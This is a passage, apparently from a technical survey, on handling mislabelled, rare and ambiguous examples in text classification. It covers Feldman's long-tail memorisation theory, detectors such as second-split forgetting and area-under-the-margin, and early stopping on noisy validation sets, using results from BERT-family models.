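### Four kinds of example with high loss

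Maini and colleagues divide hard examples into mislabelled, rare and complex ones. A rare example belongs to a subgroup with only a few members in the dataset. A complex example may belong to a large subgroup, but that subgroup needs a more complicated rule, or more training data, than the rest. Ambiguous examples are a fourth kind. The table gives one review of each kind. Its last column is predicted from how cross-entropy works, not measured.

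| Kind | Review | Recorded label | Effect of adding more reviews of the same kind, carefully labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | "Lacks depth" | positive | Loss rises, because the new reviews say "negative" |
| Rare | "Ruined every other thriller for me..." | positive | Loss falls after a few |
| Complex | One that "starts out with tremendous promise" and ends in clichés | negative | Loss falls slowly, after many |
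| Ambiguous | "of how horrible we are to ourselves and each other" | positive | Loss settles near 0.69 if annotators split evenly |

A developer cannot tell a rare but correct example from a mislabelled one by a single loss value, because the two differ in how the loss would change with data the developer does not have.

An example can also be both rare and complex. Zheng and Jiang ranked SST-2 reviews by how much DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had to memorise them. In the tenth of negative reviews that needed the most memorising, an average of 35.8% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23.2% across all negative reviews and 14.9% in the tenth that needed the least. The words that needed the most memorising suggested the opposite label, such as "tremendous promise" in the negative review above. Reviews that mix praise and criticism are both unusual and hard to classify.

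In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of rare example: members of small classes, and atypical members of a class of any size. The thriller review is atypical, since positive reviews as a whole are common. Counting labels would therefore not reveal it, though it would reveal a small class.

The share of high-loss examples that are mislabelled depends on the dataset. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which other researchers have relabelled, and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Of the images that all 66 standard classifiers trained with ImageNet labels got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. A further 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object in which no classifier named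 anything present. These figures imply that all 66 classifiers failed on about 21% of the mislabelled images but under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Failure by many models is therefore strong evidence of a label error in ImageNet. But its validation set has the same number of images in every class, and correct examples would probably make up more of the failures in a dataset with very small classes.

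For ambiguous texts, asking people for their reasons may work better than looking at losses. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators explained each label they gave to pairs of sentences, then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. A label with a valid explanation counts as legitimate disagreement even if most annotators chose another. GPT-4 was the best automatic system at telling errors from disagreements, but it did worse than people. Models released since early 2024 may do better.

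### Feldman's long-tail argument

One might accept the loss of some rare examples as the price of removing errors. Feldman argued that this price can be high, and that a learner often has to memorise the labels of unusual examples to reach the best possible accuracy. The argument has four steps:

1. Each class is a mixture of many subgroups whose frequencies have a long tail. A few subgroups are common, and a large number of uncommon ones together make up a substantial share of the data.
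2. A learner does not know the frequencies in advance, and often cannot predict a subgroup's label until it has seen a member.
3. In any dataset of n examples, some subgroups appear exactly once. Feldman calls these examples singletons.
4. One sighting does not show whether a subgroup is worth learning. Its frequency may be around 1/n, in which case it will turn up again in new data about as often as it did in training, or so low that it will practically never return.

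A learner that does not fit singletons, the examples that are alone in their subgroup, misses the useful ones as well as the useless ones. In an invented dataset of n = 50,000 texts, based on one of Feldman's examples, half of all text comes from 25,000 useful subgroups with a frequency of 1/n each. The other half comes from an enormous number of outlier subgroups with a frequency of 1/n² each. About 9,200 of the useful subgroups will appear exactly once, alongside about 25,000 outliers. So about 27% of the singletons are worth memorising, but nothing in the dataset distinguishes them from the outliers.

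Feldman's theorem turns the argument into a lower bound on error:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subgroup, and E is an average over the possible frequencies. The formula for τ₁ follows from Bayes' rule. A subgroup of frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighting each possible frequency by that probability gives τ₁, the expected frequency of a subgroup seen once, and n cancels. In the simplest version of the model, a learner that gets a singleton wrong gets its whole subgroup wrong, so each such mistake adds τ₁ to the error on new data.

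Feldman works this out for Zipf frequencies, which word frequencies roughly follow and where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. Getting all 8,500 of them wrong would lower accuracy by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 points. A learner that guesses among ten equally common classes is right a tenth of the time, so it loses about 7 points, on top of a best achievable error of about 15%. With two classes, guessing is right half the time, so the loss is 4 points, on top of a best achievable error of 8.5%.

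Suppose every subgroup is either so rare that it will never appear again or common enough to appear dozens of times. The training set may still contain many singletons, but they are all outliers, and Feldman proves that ignoring them barely increases the error on new data. The harm from ignoring singletons therefore depends on how much of the data lies in subgroups with a frequency near 1/n, not on the number of singletons.

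### When the recorded label may be wrong

The bound above assumes that all labels are correct. Feldman extends it to wrong labels by multiplying the extra error from each unfitted singleton by a margin, the probability that the recorded label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. In the two-class Zipf example, suppose the recorded label is the learner's only clue to a singleton's true label. With a noise rate of 20%, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so guessing adds 2.4 points of error instead of 4. At 40%, it adds 0.8 points.

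Usually the learner does have other clues, because the rest of the dataset says something about each text. Let q be the probability of the recorded label judging from the other examples alone, and let ε be the noise rate. With two classes and random errors, the recorded label is correct with probability

q(1 − ε) / [q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε]

This is above one half exactly when q is greater than ε. The table uses invented values of q for two of the reviews, both recorded as positive.

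| Review | q | ε = 2% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lacks depth" | 0.04 | 67% | 44% | 27% | 14% |
| "Ruined every other thriller for me..." | 0.10 | 84% | 68% | 50% | 31% |

A learner should fit the thriller review at a noise rate of 5% but not at 20%, although the text and its label are the same, so no fixed limit on the loss can suit both datasets. The table also shows that memorising a wrong label can do harm when the example comes from a well-represented subgroup. In that case q is tiny, the recorded label is probably wrong, and fitting it can spoil predictions for similar texts. Feldman argues that most standard benchmarks have few errors, mainly on atypical examples, which would explain why their training recipes lead models to memorise so readily.

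### Objections and tests

The independence of the subgroups is the most doubtful assumption for text. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) build on Feldman's model and concede that independence is a significant simplification for natural language. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it, provided that useful and irrelevant information occur together and the learner cannot distinguish them. Pre-training makes the assumption even less plausible. A language model trained on millions of film discussions may have learned that "ruined every other thriller for me" is praise before it sees any labelled reviews, in which case it does not need to memorise that example.

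Another objection is that memorisation seems unnecessary, because in experiments by Arpit and colleagues some training techniques made networks worse at fitting random labels without hurting their accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly but scored at most 78% on new images, so they must have memorised many of those labels.

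Privacy-preserving training provides some indirect support. It limits how much any one example can influence the model, which rules out memorising individual labels. Feldman cites results in which such training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. But private training also adds random noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

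Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory more directly on images. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images, and for each image compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of the images had a memorisation value of 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. On inspection, the images with high values included both atypical and mislabelled ones. Removing the mislabelled ones should raise accuracy, which may partly explain why the difference was small. As Feldman's theory predicts, they also found test images on which accuracy clearly depended on a memorised training image. There were 1,462 of these, and 1,298 of them depended on just one training image.

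Zheng and Jiang repeated the removal test on text. Without the 30% most memorised SST-2 reviews, DistilBERT lost 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 when they removed 30% at random. Removing the most memorised examples also lowered performance more than removing random ones for sentence-pair inference and for sorting questions by topic. The losses on SST-2 are much smaller than Feldman's 4 points for two classes, but Zheng and Jiang trained only the last two of the model's six layers and its output layer, which may have limited how much it could memorise.

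### How many examples BERT needs to learn a class

Feldman's argument also assumes that fitting one example improves predictions on others like it, but BERT often fails to do this for small classes. Tänzer and colleagues deleted all but a fixed number of the sentences that contained place names from the CoNLL-2003 news articles, then did the same for the "miscellaneous" class of names. BERT needed about 25 examples of a class before it began to predict that class correctly on validation data. Its score then rose quickly and levelled off at about 100 examples. In JNLPBA, a set of biomedical texts, BERT needed nearly 50 examples to start predicting a class correctly, and its score took more examples to level off.

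With fewer example sentences, BERT's training score for place names stayed about the same, but its validation score collapsed. It had memorised the labels of the few examples it had without learning what place names have in common. A developer who saw only the training score would not see the problem.

These thresholds are for whole classes, which are harder to learn than the subgroups in Feldman's theory. Place names vary so much that learning "Oslo" is a place helps little in recognising "Lake Chad". In Feldman's terms, 25 place names might be 25 different subgroups. The thresholds may also depend on the final layer, which has to learn each class from scratch. Tänzer and colleagues replaced it with a method that averages BERT's representations of the examples in each class and assigns a new word to the class with the nearest average. This method did considerably better than ordinary BERT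 when a class had few examples.

### Forgetting on a second half of the data

Since the loss at one moment cannot separate rare examples from errors, some researchers track what happens to each example over time. Maini and colleagues go further and change the training data halfway through. Their method, second-split forgetting, has three steps:

1. Divide the training set at random into halves A and B, and train a model on A until it fits every recorded label there.
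2. Continue training the same model on B alone.
3. After each epoch, check the model's predictions on A. An example's forgetting time is the epoch after which the model never again predicts its recorded label.

B should contain correctly labelled examples of every common subgroup. Once the model stops training on "Lacks depth" with the label "positive", dozens of short complaints labelled "negative" should quickly change its prediction back to "negative". A rare example has few or no similar examples in B to push its prediction in a consistent direction, so the learned prediction should fade slowly. A complex example has similar examples in B with the same label, so the model should continue to get it right.

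Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. After a suitable amount of training on B, the model has forgotten the wrong label but still remembers the rare example's label. If training on B continues indefinitely, it forgets both. The proof assumes that B contains no errors and no rare examples, and that different subgroups share no features.

The method was tested on image sets in which 10% of the labels had been flipped at random. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

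| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events during ordinary training | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.781 |
| Epoch at which the model learns the label for good | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| Share of epochs with a correct prediction | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Total confidence in the recorded label | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
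| Learning and forgetting ranks combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

The paper's main comparison for CIFAR-10 is between forgetting time, at 0.94, and measures from a single pass of training, at 0.58 to 0.90. That range excludes total confidence, which did slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the share of correct epochs also did better than forgetting time. The combined score is more consistent.

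The stronger argument for forgetting time is that it is less likely to flag rare examples as errors. In a test with subgroups of 32 to 500 images, the epoch at which the model learned an image depended strongly on the size of its subgroup, but the forgetting time hardly did. When Maini and colleagues removed the images that the model had learned last, accuracy fell more than when they removed images at random. Removing the images it forgot first improved accuracy when the labels contained errors, and reduced accuracy less than random removal when the labels were correct.

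For text, they fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and listed ten reviews that it had forgotten by the third epoch of training on the second half of the data. All ten were mislabelled, including "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", recorded as negative. This shows that the top of the ranking is reliable, but it doesn't show how many errors the method misses or how many rare reviews come next in the ranking. The thriller review would be a difficult case because it is a rare example made of common words. The second half would contain many negative reviews with "ruined" in them, and training on these would probably change its prediction to "negative" as quickly as training on short complaints does for "Lacks depth". The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that subgroups share no features.

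The method also depends on the learning rate, the size of each training step. If it is too low the model forgets nothing, and if it is too high it forgets nearly everything. Systematic errors should be harder to detect than random ones. A keyword rule, for example, makes the same mistakes in both halves, so training on the second half would reinforce the wrong labels from the first.

### Data maps and margin scores

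Dataset cartography and the area under the margin take less computation, since both use only the model's outputs during training. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) records the probability that the model gives to an example's recorded label after each epoch. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Plotting one against the other gives a map with three regions. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, and hard-to-learn ones have low confidence and low variability. The paper calls examples with high variability ambiguous, though people may find the text perfectly clear.

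Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, use the raw scores instead. The margin is the score of the recorded class minus the highest score of any other class, and the area under the margin is its average over the training epochs. With two classes, the margin equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of the recorded class, so both methods use the same information. The table applies both methods to invented probabilities.

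| Review | p after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "...under-appreciated little gem..." | 0.90, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 3.75 |
| "Lacks depth" | 0.10, 0.04, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −2.85 |
| "Ruined every other thriller..." | 0.08, 0.05, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −2.62 |
| "of how horrible we are..." | 0.30, 0.70, 0.45, 0.80, 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

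Both methods can pick out the ambiguous fragment, but they cannot distinguish the mislabelled review from the rare but correctly labelled one if both labels are equally hard for the model to fit.

Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard-to-learn examples are often labelling errors, but that training on them can still be useful. They trained RoBERTa on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which the model must work out whom a missing word refers to, and tested it on similar sentences from another source. Training on the easiest third gave 83.9% accuracy, a random third 85.6%, the hardest third 87.2% and the most variable third 87.6%. Training on the full set gave 86.0%. Deleting all the hard-to-learn examples as errors would therefore remove some of the most useful data.

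Pleiss and colleagues offer a way to choose the cut-off. They move a random part of the training set into an extra, fake class. Nothing about these examples fits that class, so the model can learn their labels only by memorising them, and their margins resemble those of mislabelled examples. The researchers treat any real example with a margin below the 99th percentile of the fake ones as an error. A second run with different fake examples checks those used as fakes in the first. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, the method cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% from training on the correctly labelled images alone. It worked less well when there were few errors and many classes. In CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had negative margins.

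The results did not carry over to SST-2. When Talukdar and colleagues applied the same procedure with DistilBERT, the recommended cut-off consistently did worse than no filtering. With the cut-off lowered to the first percentile, accuracy was 88.02% with filtering and 87.91% without, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. The benefit was slightly larger when they planted errors. With 40% of the labels flipped, filtering raised accuracy from 82.70% to 84.26%, and reversing the suspect labels instead of deleting them gave 85.96%. Each of these comparisons used a single seed. The filter caught about 60 to 65% of the planted errors.

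Many of the deleted examples were correct, and they overlapped heavily with the hard-to-learn region of the data map. The clearest cases come from CoLA, a set of sentences that linguists marked as grammatical or not. One group of these sentences describes a boy playing the piano in closely similar wording. Talukdar and colleagues suggest that in such a group the model relies on superficial cues, such as which words occur together. It then favours the label whose sentences are most alike in structure and vocabulary, and gives low margins to the others, whether or not their labels are right. A grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one can share nearly every word, whereas classes of images tend to look different from each other.

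More recent detectors combine several signals. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes of medical images. This spread stayed high for mislabelled images and fell for most correctly labelled ones. It also stayed high for some hard images with correct labels, so the method adds a second measure.

### Small classes with wrong labels

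Even when every class has the same noise rate, errors make up a larger share of the texts labelled as belonging to a small class, as in the earlier example of the mixed reviews. If only 100 of 10,000 texts in ten classes truly belong to a class, uniform errors at a rate of 10% will give it more wrong labels than correct ones. Giving that class extra weight, the usual remedy for class imbalance, would also give extra weight to the errors.

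Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* that real annotators tend to mistake rare categories for common ones, as when a doctor records a rare lung condition as pneumonia. They simulated such errors on CIFAR-10 photographs, and with 40% errors the largest class went from ten times the size of the smallest to 25 times. They also tested co-teaching, in which two networks each select low-loss examples for the other to train on. Its accuracy fell from 82.6% with 10% errors to 29.6% with 40%, while the accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy training fell from 75.5% to 59.4%.

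The small-loss rule, which treats examples with low loss as correctly labelled, probably makes the wrong choice for rare examples because a model that has seen mostly common classes predicts a common class for them. The loss is then low if the recorded label is that common class, so the rule keeps the error, and high if the recorded label is the correct rare class, so the rule discards a correct example.

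Correcting labels can also go wrong in small classes, even when it removes many errors overall. In *CARE*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100 with half its labels wrong. They then tried three corrected versions of the labels.

| Labels used for training | Noise rate | Accuracy, common classes | Accuracy, rare classes | Accuracy, all classes |
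|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0% | 86.2 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| Recorded labels | 50% | 79.6 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Same correction rule for all classes, first setting | 24% | 80.6 | 78.2 | 79.6 |
| Same correction rule for all classes, second setting | 25% | 77.0 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| Stricter rule for rare classes | 28% | 81.4 | 80.2 | 80.9 |

Halving the noise rate raised accuracy by 0.1 points in one setting and lowered it by 2.7 points in the other. The stricter rule compares the recorded label with the predictions of two classifiers, and requires closer agreement in rare classes than in common ones. It left more errors in place but gave the best accuracy.

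*Dual-granularity Sinkhorn Distillation for Enhanced Learning from Long-tailed Noisy Data* (2025) is more optimistic about combining separate remedies for class imbalance and wrong labels. Imbalance concerns the whole dataset while a wrong label concerns one example, so in principle a model built for each problem could guide the final classifier without conflict. The method improved results on the paper's image benchmarks. But when annotators mistake rare classes for common ones, each error also changes the class sizes, so the two problems are not independent.

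These experiments all use images. For text, the nearest recent evidence concerns labelling rules. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tested error detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets, including the Hausa headlines, where half the rule-made labels are wrong. Detection improved with calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. Rules do worst on the kinds of text they cover poorly, so in rule-labelled data an unusual text is more likely than an ordinary one to be mislabelled.

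## Early stopping on a validation set

A network usually learns the correct labels before it memorises the wrong ones, so a developer can try to stop training in between. The usual method is to measure the model's accuracy on the validation set after every epoch and save a copy whenever accuracy improves. Training stops once accuracy has not improved for a fixed number of epochs, called the patience, and the developer keeps the last saved copy. With a patience of two and accuracies of 88%, 91%, 90% and 89%, training stops after the fourth epoch and the developer keeps the model from the second.

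Early stopping assumes that the model learns the correct labels first, that the validation score shows when it starts to learn the wrong ones, and that the skipped epochs would have taught it little of value. These assumptions hold fairly well for random errors in common kinds of text, but less well for systematic errors and rare examples.

### Why a network can learn the correct labels first

For random errors, the settling phase in BERT and the proof for linear classifiers both support the first assumption. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a similar result for a neural network with one hidden layer. The training points lie in K tight clusters of roughly equal size. Points in the same cluster share a true class, and a class can have several clusters. The classes are numbers between −1 and 1, at least δ apart.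 At most a share ρ of the labels in each cluster are then changed.

The theorem says that if the hidden layer is wide enough and ρ is at most δ/8, training reaches a network that predicts the true class of every training point, including the mislabelled ones. This takes a number of steps roughly proportional to K at most. With two classes at −1 and 1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. With four evenly spaced classes the limit falls to one in twelve. The proof runs as follows:

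1. The gap between the recorded labels and the predictions is the sum of two parts, the true labels minus the predictions and the recorded labels minus the true ones.
2. A small change to the weights moves the predictions for similar points together. Only a few kinds of change, about one per cluster, have a large effect on the predictions.
3. The true labels are constant within each cluster, so these few changes are enough to learn them. Scattered errors differ from point to point, so fitting them requires the many changes that have little effect.
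4. Gradient descent therefore learns the true labels in a few steps and needs far more to fit the errors. To give two neighbouring points different labels, the weights must also move a long way from their starting values, and the distance grows as the points get closer together.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Li and colleagues replaced up to half of the labels with random ones. A network that stopped training early still predicted the true label for nearly all its training images.

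The label errors in this theorem need not be random, as long as they make up a small share of every cluster. A keyword rule can break this condition. If it labels every headline about Nigerian politics as "Nigeria", a whole cluster has the wrong label, and the network learns that label as early as it learns any correct one. The theorem also excludes rare examples, because it requires clusters of roughly equal size and a review unlike any other forms a cluster by itself.

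When keyword rules supply the training labels, what a model learns first depends on its pre-training. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, fine-tuned three versions of RoBERTa on such labels. Two had been pre-trained on only 1 million or 10 million words, and the third, the standard RoBERTa, on thousands of times more. Throughout training, the researchers compared each model's test-set predictions with both the rules' labels and the correct ones. The two models with little pre-training fitted the rules' labels faster than the correct ones and struggled to do better than the rules. The standard model's predictions agreed more with the correct labels at first, then moved towards the rules' labels. Early stopping can help such a model if the developer can tell when this shift begins.

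### What a noisy validation score measures

A validation set usually contains the same kinds of error as the training set. For uniform errors, it is easy to work out what the score then means. Suppose a model has true accuracy a, there are k classes, and the noise rate is ε. The model's prediction can match the recorded label in two ways:

- The prediction is correct and the label is intact, which has probability a(1 − ε).
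- The prediction is wrong, and the error happened to produce the same wrong class. This has probability (1 − a)ε/(k − 1), because an error is equally likely to produce any of the other k − 1 classes.

The accuracy on noisy labels is the sum, which can be rearranged into a straight line in a:

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε/(k − 1) = ε/(k − 1) + a × [1 − εk/(k − 1)]

The line slopes upwards when the bracket is positive, which means that ε is below (k − 1)/k. This limit is 50% for two classes and 75% for four. Below it, the model with the best expected score on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. The table applies the formula to two models in a four-class task.

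| Noise rate | Score of a 90% accurate model | Score of an 80% accurate model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 72.7 | 65.3 | 7.3 |
| 40% | 55.3 | 50.7 | 4.7 |
| 60% | 38.0 | 36.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 29.3 | 28.7 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 20.7 | 21.3 | −0.7 |

The ranking is right up to 75% label errors, but the differences between models shrink, and a small validation set may not detect them. Suppose that on 6% of texts the model from one epoch is right and the model from another is wrong, and that on 4% the reverse is true, so the first model is 2 points better. With 40% uniform errors, the expected difference in their scores is only 0.9 points. On a validation set of 200 texts, the worse model would score higher by chance about 27% of the time, compared with 16% if the 200 labels were clean. On 12,000 texts, this would almost never happen.

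*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) derived the same formula and tested it on handwritten digits with 36% uniform errors. The scores at successive epochs lay almost exactly on the predicted line. The paper also proved that only uniform errors guarantee a correct ranking for every set of models and every dataset.

With single-flip errors, a noisy validation set can rank a worse model above a better one. Again take four classes and a noise rate of 40%, with all the errors in a class going to one confusable class. A model that is 80% accurate, and whose mistakes all fall in the confusable class, scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% on the noisy set. A model that is 85% accurate, but whose mistakes all fall in other classes, scores 0.85 × 0.6 = 51%. The worse model scores higher because some of its mistakes match the wrong labels.

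Toner and Storkey trained decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, on data with 42% single-flip errors. The tree depth that scored best on noisy labels was 18% less accurate on clean labels than the best depth. But when they trained a neural network on the same data, the noisy and clean scores peaked at almost the same epoch. They then compared noisy and clean validation sets on ten image datasets, with various kinds of error and six loss functions. In 93% of these settings, stopping on noisy labels did as well as stopping on clean ones, allowing for variation between runs. They call this surprising and cannot fully explain it. The two stopping methods gave different results once errors were so frequent that a wrong label became the most likely one for some class.

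Early stopping on a noisy validation set beat training for the full number of epochs in 75% of the settings. One exception was CIFAR-10, an image dataset, with label errors that depended on the class. There, full training did better with all six loss functions, in one case by 84.8% to 74.9%. Clean validation labels did not fix this, so errors in the validation set were not the cause. Training stopped after ten epochs without improvement, which may have been too soon, since validation scores can dip and then recover.

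### When a keyword rule labels the validation set

If the rule that labelled the training data also labelled the validation set, the validation score measures only how often the model agrees with the rule. Suppose the rule is right on half of the texts, as with the Hausa headlines. A model that copies the rule perfectly scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 50%. Now take a model with a true accuracy of 80%, whose mistakes are independent of the rule's. The model and the rule are both right on 40% of texts and give the same wrong label on at most 10%, so the model scores at most 50%. A perfect classifier also scores 50%, so early stopping on this set would choose the model that copies the rule.

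A developer can detect some of this copying by checking a small sample of the labels to estimate how many are wrong. If 20% are wrong, a model can agree with the recorded labels on more than 80% of texts only by repeating some of the errors. A model with a validation score of 90% then gives the rule's wrong answer on at least 10% of all texts.

Zhu and colleagues (2022) measured how much the type of error matters. They trained BERT on four datasets and always used noisy validation labels to decide when to stop. IMDB and AG-News, a set of 120,000 news articles in four topics, had planted errors, while the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines had errors from keyword rules. They repeated each experiment five or ten times with different random choices. They also combined early stopping with each of four techniques for handling wrong labels: adding the true transition matrix to the end of the model, learning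 such a matrix during training, co-teaching, and label smoothing, which mixes each recorded label with an even spread over all classes. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels in per cent. The fourth column gives the best result from the four techniques in each case.

| Dataset and errors | Training to convergence | Early stopping | Early stopping with the best technique | Clean training labels |
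|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 40% uniform | 84.5 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 94.4 |
| AG-News, 70% uniform | 43.8 | 85.5 | 86.6 | 94.4 |
| AG-News, 45% single-flip | 64.7 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 94.4 |
| IMDB, 40% | 65.1 | 85.9 | 89.4 | 94.0 |
| IMDB, 45% | 59.0 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 94.0 |
| Yorùbá, 33% from rules | 63.9 | 64.7 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| Hausa, 50% from rules | 47.0 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 83.6 |

For planted errors, most of the improvement came from early stopping. It nearly doubled accuracy on AG-News when 70% of the labels were wrong, bringing it to about 9 points below the result with clean labels (about 10% in the paper's summary). For the Hausa headlines, early stopping made no difference, and accuracy was almost 37 points lower than with clean labels (up to 35% in the summary), although the noise rate was only 50%.

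The extra techniques added less than 4 points for planted errors and less than 1.5 for errors from rules. No technique was best everywhere, and a developer would not know in advance which to choose. Co-teaching was best on IMDB but scored only 31.7% on Hausa, 15 points below ordinary training. The nearly 4-point gain on AG-News required the true transition matrix, which a developer would have to estimate in practice.

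Zhu and colleagues also compared noisy and clean validation sets. For planted errors, the choice usually changed test accuracy by less than 0.5 points, but by about 2 points at the highest noise rates. The difference was about 1.9 points for Yorùbá and 1.1 for Hausa, so a clean validation set would have raised the Hausa result from 47% to only about 48%. Training apparently never produced a good model that early stopping could have saved, so the main problem was that the network did not learn the correct labels first.

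The losses at the stopping point support this. With 70% uniform errors, loss separated wrong from correct labels with an AUC above 0.9. On the rule-labelled headlines the AUC was much lower, because BERT fitted both kinds of label at similar rates. The Hausa labels are an extreme case because most headlines labelled "Nigeria" belong to another topic.

Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, tried further techniques on the same headlines. The best one trains two classifiers on top of a shared BERT and learns only from examples on which they agree. It raised accuracy from 47.0% to 49.3% for Hausa and from 64.7% to 68.1% for Yorùbá. The baseline scores match figures in the 2022 study to the hundredth of a point, so they probably come from the same runs. Agro and Aldarmaki also added label errors, copied from real disagreements between annotators,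 to two other datasets and found no significant gain from any technique.

### Clean examples for validation or for training

The 2022 results suggest that a noisy validation set is good enough when the label errors are random. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the same is true when the labels come from rules, using eight English datasets. Four are for classifying texts (AG-News, IMDB, Yelp reviews, and questions sorted by type of answer), two are for identifying the relation between two things named in a text, and two are for finding names. In the six datasets other than name-finding, a majority vote of the rules gave the correct label for between 55% and 81% of texts.

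Some of the rules can cause systematic errors. One IMDB rule labels a review positive if a word such as "would" or "definitely" appears anywhere before "recommend". A review that says "I would never recommend this film" would therefore get a positive label, unless other rules outvoted this one.

The study tested ordinary fine-tuning on the rules' labels and four more complex methods. One learns a weight for each training example from a small clean set, another learns to correct the labels, and the other two train the model further on its own confident predictions. The researchers chose each method's settings and stopping point in three ways: with clean validation labels, with validation labels from the same rules, and with no validation data, using settings picked at random. They then compared each model's test score with that of the rules. A model is only worth deploying if it beats the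 rules, since they can already classify text without it.

All five methods did better than the labelling rules when the validation labels were clean, but only barely better when the rules had made those labels. With rule-made labels, the models were no better than those with random settings. Only three methods could run without validation data, and they did about as well as the rules or worse.

Zhu and colleagues varied the number of clean validation examples from 5 to 50 per class and found that most of the benefit came by about 30 per class, or about 200 sentences for name-finding. Because those examples could have been used for training instead, the researchers also trained RoBERTa on the clean examples alone, for a fixed 6,000 steps and with no validation set. They compared this with COSINE, one of the best elaborate methods, which used the same clean examples for validation and thousands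 of rule-labelled ones for training.

| Task | Clean examples at which direct training caught up with COSINE |
|---|---|
| Text classification, three of four datasets | 10 per class |
| AG-News | About 20 per class, with one of the training methods |
| Relations between things named in a text | 10 to 20 per class |
| Names in CoNLL-2003 | 50 sentences or fewer |
| Names in OntoNotes, with 18 types of name | 400 sentences |

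With fewer than 5 examples per class, COSINE was better. Even the 400 OntoNotes sentences are only 0.3% of the rule-labelled sentences that COSINE trained on. The training loss usually levelled off within 300 steps, so the 6,000 steps were far more than necessary, but the extra training did no harm. Early stopping matters much less when the labels are correct.

The rule-made labels still had some value. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on them first and then on the clean examples, which matched or beat the elaborate methods even with 5 clean examples per class. The advantage over using only clean examples shrank as the number of clean examples grew, and with 50 per class it was below 1% on six of the eight datasets.

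The second round of training worked best when the clean labels contradicted the rules on about half the examples, and much worse when they agreed on more than 70%. An annotator with limited time should therefore include many texts that the rules probably get wrong.

All eight datasets are in English, which has strong pre-trained models. The researchers expect rule-made labels to be more useful in languages without such models.

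### Stopping without held-out labels

Even a noisy validation set has a cost, because the developer takes its examples from the training set. Some stopping rules avoid this by watching the model's behaviour on its own training data. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose one called Label Wave:

1. After each epoch, record the class that the model predicts for every training example.
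2. Count the examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last few epochs to smooth out chance variation.
4. Stop at the first low point of the average, confirmed by a few epochs without a lower value, and keep the model from that point.

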